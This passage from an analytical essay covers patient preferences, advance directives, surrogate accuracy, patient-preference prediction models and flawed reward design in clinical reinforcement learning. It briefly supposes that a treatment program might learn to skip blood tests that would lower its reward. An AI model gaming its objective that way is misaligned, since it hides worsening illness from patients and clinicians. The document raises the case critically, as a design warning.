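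Critics of Paul reply that people can learn a good deal about an experience before having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several ways, including having similar experiences, using imagination and listening to people who have been through it. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that a new experience's resemblance to familiar ones gives people partial knowledge of it, which is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. A patient does not need to know exactly what intensive care is like if she can work out that it would probably be very unpleasant.

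These replies are partly right, but similar experiences can mislead. Donaldson and colleagues interviewed one person who had undergone many anaesthetics but found sedation in intensive care very different. Other people's reports help a patient only if she knows which ones apply to her. Another participant recalled people who had spent two days in intensive care after planned surgery and thought it was brilliant, but their experience is a poor guide for someone who arrives as an emergency.

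Donaldson and colleagues also asked what chance of survival would make the participants willing to go through intensive care again. The median answer was 30%, but answers ranged from 1% to 90%, and one person would refuse whatever the chance. The sample was small, and these participants remembered more of their treatment than patients in other studies. Still, having been through intensive care clearly did not lead them to agree. A 43-year-old firefighter said he would not repeat those days for any amount of money, yet he would accept a one in a hundred chance to see his boys. Somebody without children could remember the same suffering and refuse that chance.

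Better information also does not solve the other half of Paul's problem. If an illness would change what a patient cares about, she might predict the change perfectly and still not know whether to decide by her present preferences or her future ones.

### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have faced a similar problem for decades, because no contract can cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Even this seemingly complete agreement does not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

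Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot think of every situation, and covering even the foreseeable ones takes time and money. Some conditions are also impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Parties who expect to learn more may leave gaps deliberately, planning to renegotiate or to let a court that will know more than they do now settle the question.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and that these gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare a robot with a human worker, both rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When somebody puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases, but the worker walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases either.

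She avoids breaking the vase because her contract also contains implied terms. She knows that most people would think it wrong to break it, that her employer might dock her pay or fire her, and that she would feel guilty. If she and her employer disagree about what the job required, they can renegotiate or go to court. A robot with only the written reward has no implied terms, no knowledge of what people think is wrong, no penalties or guilt to avoid, and no way to settle a disagreement about the job.

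Adding a rule against breaking things would not be enough. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. But if those patients believe the vase is sacred, they may care a great deal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an AI system would have to learn to predict what a community would consider wrong in a given situation, instead of following a fixed list of the community's values.

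Unlike the simple robot in this example, a modern language model has learned from enormous amounts of human writing and could probably guess that it should avoid the vase. But even a good guess about what people usually want lacks the agreement of the person concerned, which renegotiation provides.

A patient's goals are also harder to write down than the terms of a contract. The buyer of the peas could easily have said what should happen after a hurricane if somebody had asked, but a patient who is torn between two treatments, or who cannot imagine life after one of them, may have no answer. Filling the gap then means making a new decision for her or with her. Questionnaires, relatives and predictive models can narrow some of these gaps, but they cannot uncover an answer the patient does not have.

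### An advance directive and a curable pneumonia

An advance directive is a document recording what treatment a person would want if they could no longer decide. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that these documents are legally binding in some circumstances.

Suppose a woman of 74 watches her brother spend his last four months on a ventilator after a stroke, and then signs a directive refusing mechanical ventilation. Three years later, still in good health, she catches bacterial pneumonia and becomes too delirious to discuss her treatment. Her doctors think a week on a ventilator, while antibiotics clear the infection, would give her a 90% chance of returning to her old life. Without the ventilator, she will probably die.

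The words of the directive cover this case, so software that treats every recorded refusal as a constraint would remove the ventilator from the list of options. Unlike a system with only the text, clinicians can use background knowledge and consult other people. They know that people who refuse ventilation are often thinking of permanent dependence on a machine, so they may doubt that she meant to refuse a week's treatment for a curable infection. They can ask her daughter, who remembers what she said about her brother. If the family disagrees, they can turn to an ethics committee or a court.

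Doctors cannot renegotiate an advance directive with the patient when it applies, because it takes effect only once she can no longer discuss it. If she has refused a ventilator, they could still put her on one and ask her about it when she recovers. That would leave her able to reconsider, which letting her die would not. But as a general policy it would defeat the purpose of refusing in advance, since doctors could override any refusal of life-saving treatment on the grounds that they could ask the patient later.

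A generous reading of a directive can also become an excuse for ignoring it. In *Malette v. Shulman*, the card refusing blood covered the kind of emergency that occurred, so the doctor did not have to infer what the patient wanted. The woman with pneumonia is a harder case because she could have signed her directive for either of two reasons. She may want to avoid what happened to her brother, in which case she would gladly accept a week on the machine. Or she may dread the machine itself, like the former patient who would refuse intensive care whatever the chance of survival.

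Some patients deliberately leave decisions to somebody else. *Content analysis of Advance Directives completed by patients with advanced cancer* examined 125 directives from six European countries. In 62% of them, the patient asked for CPR if the physician considered it medically appropriate in the actual situation. Like a contract that deliberately leaves a gap for a court to fill, this gives the decision to someone who will know much more about the circumstances. It may also leave the physician to decide how much weight each of the patient's goals should get. The regional spending data suggest that doctors can differ greatly about which treatment is appropriate.

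The woman could have written a longer directive that refused ventilation except for curable infections. That would have saved her from this pneumonia. But if she later caught a curable pneumonia in the last month of a terminal cancer, doctors following the same directive would put her on a ventilator when she might have wanted only to be comfortable.

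## How much can questionnaires, relatives and predictive models recover?

Many patients have fairly stable priorities that they have never put into numbers. Researchers can estimate these priorities by asking patients to choose between hypothetical treatments. When a patient can no longer answer, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. Researchers are testing whether statistical models and language models can predict this.

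### Turning choices into weights

The myeloma study described earlier was a discrete choice experiment, which infers people's weights from their choices instead of asking for them directly. Researchers first pick the attributes, which are the features that differ between treatments, and give each one a few levels. For cancer of the larynx, one attribute might be three-year survival, with levels of 40%, 50% and 60%. Another might be the chance of losing normal speech, with levels of 20%, 50% and 80%. The researchers combine the levels into imaginary treatments and ask each patient to choose between pairs of them, such as:

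- Treatment A, with 60% survival and an 80% chance of losing normal speech.
- Treatment B, with 50% survival and a 20% chance of losing normal speech.

Analysts usually convert the choices into weights with a logit model. It multiplies each attribute of a treatment by a weight and adds the results to get a score. It then assumes that people tend to choose the treatment with the higher score, but not always:

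probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

Here e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If B is ahead by 1, it is 73%, and if B is ahead by 3, it is 95%.

Suppose a patient's weights are 0.10 for each percentage point of survival and −0.02 for each percentage point of risk to her speech. A scores 6.0 − 1.6 = 4.4 and B scores 5.0 − 0.4 = 4.6, so she would choose B about 55% of the time. In a real study nobody knows the weights beforehand, so a computer searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

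Dividing one weight by the other gives a rate of exchange, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. This patient's rate is 0.10/0.02 = 5, so she would accept up to five more percentage points of risk to her speech for one more point of survival. *Metastatic prostate cancer men's attitudes towards treatment of the local tumour*, the plan for a choice experiment, proposes using this rate to estimate how much extra survival would persuade men to accept the side effects of additional treatment. The rate is easier to interpret than the weights, which also depend on how consistently people answer. If both her weights doubled, this patient would choose B 60% of the time, but her rate of exchange would still be five.

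### Why eight answers are not enough for one person

A second patient who minds losing her speech half as much would have a weight of −0.01 for it and a rate of exchange of ten. She would choose B about 40% of the time. Over eight questions like this one, the first patient would choose B 4.4 times on average and the second 3.2 times. Either patient's actual count could easily differ from her average by one or two by chance, so a patient who chose B four times could have either set of weights.

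A group's weights are much easier to measure than one patient's. If 176 people, the number in the myeloma study, shared the first patient's weights and each answered eight such questions, they would choose B about 774 times out of 1,408. With the second patient's weights, they would choose it about 563 times. Chance would typically change each total by only about 19.

Researchers often plan such surveys with a rule of thumb: the number of people, times the number of questions each person answers, times the number of options per question, divided by the largest number of levels of any attribute, should be at least 500. *Preferences of people living with HIV for differentiated care models in Kenya* needed 67 patients by this rule, with ten questions, three options and four levels. One patient choosing between pairs of treatments with three levels per attribute would have to answer 750 questions.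 That figure is only a rough guide because the rule is meant for groups, but no clinic could ask a patient nearly that many questions.

Analysts can still estimate one person's weights from a few answers if they also use other people's answers. *Patient and physician treatment preferences in relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma* did this with a hierarchical Bayes model, which assumes that weights follow a bell curve across the sample. A patient's estimate starts near the average and moves away from it as she answers more questions. This works well for people with fairly typical weights, but someone with unusual weights may get an estimate that is much too close to the average. A bell curve also poorly describes patients who, as in the myeloma study, seem to divide into those who accept trade-offs and those who refuse them. Analysts can also get more information from each answer by using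 software that chooses the next question carefully.

### Tools for clarifying values

Some decision aids include exercises that estimate how much weight a patient gives each attribute of a treatment and show her the result. *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) found 50 studies of such tools. Sixteen used adaptive conjoint analysis, in which patients rate and rank attributes, then choose between treatments that the software selects based on their answers. Ten used simple ratings. Nine used the analytic hierarchy process, in which patients compare two attributes at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. One tool, from 1992, was for cancer of the larynx and had only two attributes, like the example above.

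Patients generally liked the tools, though some found them complex or misunderstood the results. Completion times ranged from under three minutes to more than 30. Only three of the tools let users add their own attributes, so most could not have revealed a goal the developers had missed.

It is much less clear whether the tools improve decisions. Fifteen studies measured decisional conflict, which is how uncomfortable a patient feels with a decision, but only seven of them compared the tool with something else. In three of those, adaptive conjoint analysis reduced overall conflict no more than educational material, usual care or encouraging patients to think about what mattered to them. One trial found that the analytic hierarchy process worked better than such encouragement, but another study found lower conflict after a simple ranking exercise. van Til and colleagues drew no general conclusion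 because the studies varied too much in design, measures and reporting. Only ten of the 50 studies recruited patients who were facing the decision at the time.

Comfort is also a questionable goal. A patient can feel comfortable with a treatment that does not suit her, and a good exercise might make her less comfortable by showing her that two of her goals conflict.

Eleven studies instead checked whether patients' choices matched their estimated preferences. In a trial by Witteman and colleagues, the match was closer when the tool also showed patients which options fitted their ratings. But patients may have followed what looked like advice, which would have improved the match even if the tool had estimated their preferences badly.

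### Asking relatives

When a patient cannot decide, most US states direct clinicians to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing a hypothetical situation to patient and surrogate separately and comparing their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the same researchers' 2006 review of 16 such studies, covering 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogate's answer matched the patient's about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and several studies found that physicians were less accurate.

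Later results are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%. The 2006 review found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help, and later evidence is mixed. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older Swiss couples, cites earlier research suggesting that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. If so, the discussions may make relatives more confident without making them more accurate.

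Even high agreement may reflect little knowledge of the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study that asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Across all the scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but after allowing for chance, agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, where 1 is perfect.

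### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare them, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both would probably be less accurate in general, because these scenarios were easier than most.

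The rule and the relatives are equally accurate on average, but they can be wrong about different patients. The rule gives everyone in the same situation the same answer, so it is wrong about every patient who wants something different from the majority. Relatives may make more mistakes about patients with typical wishes, but a daughter may know that her father is an exception.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey many people about hypothetical treatments and see how their answers varied with characteristics such as age, education and religion. A statistical model could then estimate what a particular patient would probably choose.

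In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to build the first such predictor based on machine learning. It predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and accuracy reached 70.6%. As in the stroke study, this figure should be compared with the share of people who gave the more common answer. If 65% wanted resuscitation, for example, always predicting "yes" would be 65% accurate.

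### A language model of one patient

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor objected that it would treat a patient according to what similar people want rather than her own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing a personalised version, the P4. Developers would further train a language model on text by or about one patient, such as emails, health records and her answers to a choice experiment. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

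It could also point to evidence. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, imagine an email from 1990 in which a man writes that he would never want to be kept alive like a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. His family could read the email and judge how relevant it is. As with the directive of the woman with pneumonia, this would be difficult, because he was thinking of one illness and may not have meant a temporary loss of speech.

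The evidence for personalised prediction is still thin. In April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 people to train an AI agent as their proxy for care planning, but mainly studied how they coped with the task and what features they wanted. NUS Medicine's page for a Singapore project, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, but gives no comparison with relatives or a simple rule, which the stroke study suggests is essential.

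Earp and colleagues are encouraged by the work of researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who used two-hour interviews with 1,052 people to build a simulation of each person. The simulations predicted answers to a general social survey with a score of about 85%, and Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical preferences would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the score is the share of answers the simulation matched divided by the share people themselves repeated two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation matched 68% of the original answers. Surrogates' accuracy is also 68%, although it was measured on different questions.

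### Is a correct prediction the patient's own decision?

*It is not about autonomy* (Annoni, 2024) argues that giving a patient the treatment she would have chosen is not enough to respect her autonomy, because she has not made the decision. This would apply even if a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) correctly predicted that an unconscious woman would refuse a feeding tube. One of the paper's examples involves a patient who can still decide. Her doctor guesses that she would welcome a placebo and gives her one without telling her. On Annoni's argument, the doctor fails to respect her autonomy even if the guess is correct.

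In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that the doctor should have asked the patient, which is impossible if she is unconscious. Other people then have to decide for her, and they respect her former autonomy more by following her values than by relying only on their own view of her interests. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors already extend autonomy this way when they follow an advance directive.

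This is a good reason to consult a prediction, but a prediction is not the patient's decision. The difference matters for software that treats a refusal as a constraint. Suppose a system predicts that 100 unconscious patients would refuse a life-saving treatment, and is right about 85. If doctors follow the predictions, 15 people who wanted treatment will die, whereas ignoring them means treating 85 people who would have refused. Someone has to weigh these errors, so the software should report the prediction and its uncertainty and leave the treatment on the list.

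In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni (2024) says such tools could honour a patient's identity and make decisions less distressing for relatives, and he does not oppose building them.

Relatives seem open to using a preference predictor but want to keep control of treatment decisions. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. A common view was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. Patients may disagree. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% still prioritised family involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

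### GPT-4 and synthetic patients

A language model might be able to learn a patient's preferences from her answers to a choice experiment instead of from her emails. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, *Value in Health*, 2026) tested this on 50 synthetic patients, generated from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and out-of-pocket cost. The researchers showed 28 of each patient's choices to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the other 20.

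GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 53% with five choices to learn from and 64% with ten, and adding more choices beyond that improved it little. It was more accurate when the two treatments were clearly different.

Cheng and colleagues describe this accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates. An earlier report on the work, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, said the model outperformed caregivers and put their typical accuracy at 50%. Both comparisons are limited because surrogates in other studies answered different questions and did not see 28 of the patient's previous choices. A comparison with an ordinary logit model fitted to the same 28 choices would be more informative.

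A study of a different task suggests that simple methods can be hard to beat. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The examples barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions, but a simple neural network trained on the same examples reached 82%.

Cheng and colleagues' follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used 605 synthetic kidney patients whose preference weights differed. GPT-4 predicted a patient's remaining choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one of her other choices, and 80.0% after seeing five. Since one choice reveals little about a person, most of this accuracy probably came from knowing what kidney patients generally prefer. Learning about the individual added at most a few percentage points.

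GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's much stronger models may well predict better, but inconsistency in patients' choices limits how much. The first patient in the larynx example chose treatment B only 55% of the time, so even a model that knew her weights exactly could predict that choice with only 55% accuracy. Without a similar calculation for the synthetic patients, we can't tell whether 70.5% is close to the best possible score or far below it.

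### Survey answers and real decisions

Synthetic patients are also simpler than real ones. They care only about the attributes in the survey, and they never become frightened or talk to their families. Even real people who answer a survey do not have to live with the consequences of their answers.

Choice experiments have a mixed record of predicting what people do. In an early meta-analysis of six studies that compared predictions with real health behaviour, the experiments correctly identified 88% of the people who took up what was offered but only 34% of those who did not, apparently because people accept offers more readily in a survey than in real life. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* reports better results, with over 93% of choices predicted correctly once the model allowed for differences in people's preferences and consistency. However, the researchers designed those choices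 to mimic real decisions, and they were unsure whether the result would hold in other contexts.

Nobody can check a prediction directly with a patient who has lost capacity. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are about to lose capacity, by comparing the predictions with what these people say shortly before losing it and, if they recover, afterwards. However, the illness may by then have changed what they want.

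It is also unclear what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues think it should identify the treatment that best fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles left him unable to agree to drugs through a drip. On their view, a good predictor might still recommend the drip, but this would count as an error in a test that compared the recommendation with his own answer.

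## What goes wrong when a system optimises an incomplete objective?

Even a developer who knows a good deal about what patients want must express those wants as numbers before a computer can optimise them. The consequences are easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of a sequence of decisions. At each step, the program receives a description of the patient, called the state, which might include age, blood pressure and recent test results. It selects an action, such as a dose, the patient moves to a new state, and a number called the reward scores the result. The program searches for the policy, the rule linking states to actions, that earns the highest total reward over the course of treatment. In healthcare, the reward often combines short-term signs of improvement with long-term outcomes such as survival (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond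 Prediction*). The program usually learns from old records, because trying out doses on patients would be dangerous.

The reward is the program's only information about what is good for the patient. If the reward omits a goal, the program will sacrifice any amount of that goal for a tiny gain in something the reward includes.

### The price of a death

*Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) simulated 1,000 cancer patients who received chemotherapy every month for six months. Higher doses shrank the tumour but were more toxic, and a large tumour and high toxicity each made death more likely. The reward included −60 for death and +15 for a cure, along with scores for changes in tumour size and well-being. Zhao and colleagues explain that they made the penalty for death high because overall survival is the main outcome in most large cancer trials,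 but this doesn't justify choosing 60 rather than 40 or 100.

The exact number can determine the dose. Suppose a patient can receive a low or a high dose, and any patient who is neither cured nor killed scores 0.

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of death | 10% | 16% |
| Chance of cure | 20% | 50% |
| Average score if death counts −60 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| Average score if death counts −100 | −7.0 | −8.5 |

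The program recommends the high dose when death is scored at −60 and the low dose when it is scored at −100, although the medical facts are the same. The recommendation switches at a score of −75.

Only the ratio between the two numbers affects the recommendations, so −120 and +30 would give the same ones as −60 and +15. A ratio of four means that one extra percentage point of risk of death is acceptable in return for four extra percentage points in the chance of cure. Some patients would accept that trade, but others, like the myeloma patients who seemed to refuse any added risk of dying from treatment, would not accept the extra risk however much it improved their chance of cure.

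Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called the −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They pointed out that the full reward needed eight scores and four thresholds, which strongly influenced the results. Their method compared whole courses of treatment without adding up the goals. But it still ranked every course the patient survived above every course in which she died, which is also a value judgment.

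A formula can contain such a judgment without explicitly weighting one outcome against another. *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* describes software that helps doctors adjust radiation doses during treatment. The software's basic reward is the chance of controlling the tumour multiplied by the chance of avoiding a complication. If radiation is certain to control the tumour and certain to cause the complication, the reward is 1 × 0 = 0. The reward is also 0 if radiation has no chance of controlling the tumour and causes no complication, though many patients would find the first result far better.

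For lung cancer, the software adds 2 to the reward if the chance of tumour control is above 70% and the chance of a complication is below 17.2%. It adds only 1 if the plan misses that target but the chance of control is above 50% and the chance of a complication is below 50%. A plan with a 71% chance of control and a 17% chance of a complication scores about 2.59, while one with 90% and 18% scores about 1.74. The software would rank the first plan higher, giving up 19 percentage points of tumour control to avoid one percentage point of complications. The developers took the target from results for whole populations, and probably did not intend it to determine how much tumour control any patient should give up to avoid a complication.

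### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical system of this kind optimised only one goal. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues built it and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors give both alongside antibiotics but disagree about how much of each to use.

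The study used the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, divided into four-hour blocks. A computer sorted the patients' conditions into 750 states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In records of 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have recommended them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. On the scale from −100 to +100, the researchers estimated the value of the policy at 84.5 and that of the doctors' decisions at 56.9, though such estimates from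 records have serious problems.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the work a few months later. They found, using the same kind of estimate, that giving no drugs usually scored better than what doctors did. They also thought the system should consider short-term goals, such as avoiding dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate was misleading because it used only patients who had received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that doctors pursuing short-term goals often give too much fluid to improve blood pressure and urine output, which makes patients less likely to survive. They had chosen survival at 90 days because "this is what matters to patients". They also stressed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use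 as a medical device.

Researchers have since used the AI Clinician to study how doctors respond to advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) based its work with clinicians on the system. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the system's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios.

Komorowski has also become more doubtful about survival as the only goal. In *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) draw on the social critic Ivan Illich, who argued that modern medicine treats death as a failure of treatment. They point out that for some frail or very ill patients, sepsis may be the natural end of life. If the training data count every such death as a failure, AI will tend to recommend more aggressive treatment. They want AI to take account of patients' stated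 preferences and advance directives, and to prompt earlier conversations about goals. They also acknowledge that a patient with reversible sepsis could die if a useful system is withheld.

### When disability is worse than death

Suppose doctors can give a woman with sepsis intensive treatment or a more limited course:

| | Intensive treatment | Limited treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 40% | 60% |
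| Survives with severe brain damage | 30% | 12% |
| Recovers | 30% | 28% |

With +100 for survival and −100 for death, intensive treatment scores +20 and limited treatment −20, so the system recommends intensive treatment. But suppose the woman's health utility for severe brain damage is −0.5, with 1 for recovery and 0 for death. Intensive treatment then scores 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and limited treatment scores 0.28 − 0.06 = 0.22. For her, and for anyone whose utility for severe brain damage is below about −0.11, the 18-percentage-point higher chance of brain damage with intensive treatment outweighs the 2-point higher chance of recovery.

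Such patients are not unusual, since most of the seriously ill people Fried and colleagues surveyed would refuse treatment that left them severely impaired. More records would not help the system serve them, because it scores every survivor +100, whether she goes home or never recognises her family again. The extra data would only make it better at finding the treatment that keeps the most people alive.

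The AI Clinician's developers excluded patients from their data if doctors appeared to have withdrawn treatment, because decisions in those cases no longer aimed at survival and would have taught the system to make strange recommendations. This was sensible if survival was the goal, but it probably removed many of the patients for whom doctors and families had put something else first.

A reward that counts only survival does less harm when the same treatment prevents both death and disability. Doses given in the first few days of sepsis, the period the AI Clinician covers, may often do both. This is less likely in the third week of intensive care, when the decision may be whether to continue treatment at all.

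### When the proxy is wrong

Survival is also hard to learn from as a reward because it comes only once, at the end, and the program has to work out which of many doses made the difference. Developers therefore often add rewards for intermediate signs of health, but these can cause other problems.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis system whose reward penalised high organ failure scores and any increase in them. The policy it learned gave less aggressive treatment to patients with severe sepsis. The system's developers blamed a shortage of severe cases in the data. The paper reports another explanation, which is that doctors had treated the severe cases aggressively, so the records did not show what happens to such patients without treatment. The records showed only that aggressive treatment went together with high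 organ failure scores, and therefore with low rewards.

Riachi and colleagues also warn that a program that chooses which tests to order might learn to avoid blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection. A bad result lowers the program's reward only if the test is done.

Doctors have made similar mistakes with proxies without using reinforcement learning. In 2000, the ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, published a trial comparing large and small ventilator breaths. Patients given large breaths had better oxygen levels at first, but 39.8% of them died, compared with 31.0% of those given small breaths. An objective based on early oxygen levels would have favoured the more dangerous setting.

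The most influential example is commercial software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs, such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the software's scores with patients' actual health at a large academic hospital.

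"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of help would have raised the Black share of automatically qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

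The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a test of its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Race was not among its inputs. The developers had chosen to predict costs, which were easy to measure and usually rose with illness. But relative to need, costs were lowest for patients who had trouble getting care, and those patients are among the people who should get extra help first.

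### Learning the reward from doctors' decisions

A developer who worries about getting a hand-written reward wrong might prefer to learn the reward from doctors' recorded decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by searching for a reward under which those decisions would have been good ones. For instance, if doctors repeatedly accept a higher risk of disability for a better chance of survival, the method assigns survival a high weight. Researchers have applied it to sepsis and mechanical ventilation.

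The method is attractive because nobody has to state any weights. Doctors may act on considerations they could not put into numbers, and some of their decisions reflect what the patient asked for. But the classical form of the method assumes that the decisions were close to optimal. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* that this is often false, because doctors differ in expertise, hospitals differ in their protocols and patients differ from each other.

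A mistaken belief can then look like a preference. Suppose a surgeon thinks an operation raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points and the chance of severe disability by 20. If she operates, she must consider a point of survival worth at least two points of disability. But suppose that, in the records, the operation improves survival by only two points. A program that assumes she knew this will infer that she values a point of survival at least ten times as much as a point of disability. Combining many surgeons' decisions would cancel out some individual mistakes, but not one that most of them share. Shared mistakes are plausible, given how much of Medicare's end-of-life spending Cutler and colleagues traced to beliefs without clinical support.

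Doctors who have all the facts right may still weigh them differently from their patients. In the breast cancer survey by Vaz-Luis and colleagues, patients were more willing than doctors to accept chemotherapy for one extra month of life. A system that learned from those doctors' decisions could copy their priorities and present them as the patient's.

A program that infers a reward from doctors' decisions may get it wrong even if the doctors follow their patients' wishes perfectly. If two patients with identical test results ask for opposite treatments and the data do not include their requests, the program has to fit a single reward to both decisions. That reward will be a compromise that may suit neither patient.

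### Learning from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues tried to avoid assuming that doctors act optimally. They learned instead from the summaries doctors write when a patient leaves hospital or dies. These summaries describe how treatment went, including details that a record of survival leaves out, such as complications, response to treatment and how well the patient recovered.

The researchers used 25,370 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis in Boston. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, read the summary of each stay, scored the patient's course from 1 to 5, and rated how informative the summary was about sepsis treatment. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and trained a neural network to give the better course a higher total reward, using the same kind of formula that analysts use to turn patients' choices into weights. Pairs counted for more if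 their scores were further apart and their summaries were more informative. A reinforcement learning program then used the network's reward to learn a policy for fluids and vasopressors.

Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries on the same scale. The model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with each other (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

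To test the policy, Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' actual doses had departed from it and whether patients did worse as the gap grew. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap was associated with about 62% higher odds of dying in hospital, similar to the figure of about 65% for a policy trained only on mortality. The new policy did better on measures of recovery. The same increase was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, a stronger link than for any of the other rewards. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

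Tan and colleagues acknowledge that these associations do not show that following the policy would help patients. The way the comparison was made may also explain part of the result. The policy favoured light treatment for less severely ill patients, so the doctors who departed furthest from it were often those who gave high doses. A day on vasopressors cannot count as a day free of organ support, so a larger gap between doctor and policy could be associated with fewer support-free days even if the policy did no good.

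It is also unclear whose preferences the system learned. The researchers gave the language model this scale:

- 1 for a sudden or early death.
- 2 for death after a long or expected decline.
- 3 for survival with a very poor outcome, such as new and lasting dependence on a ventilator or catastrophic, irreversible brain damage.
- 4 for survival with significant continuing illness.
- 5 for a good recovery.

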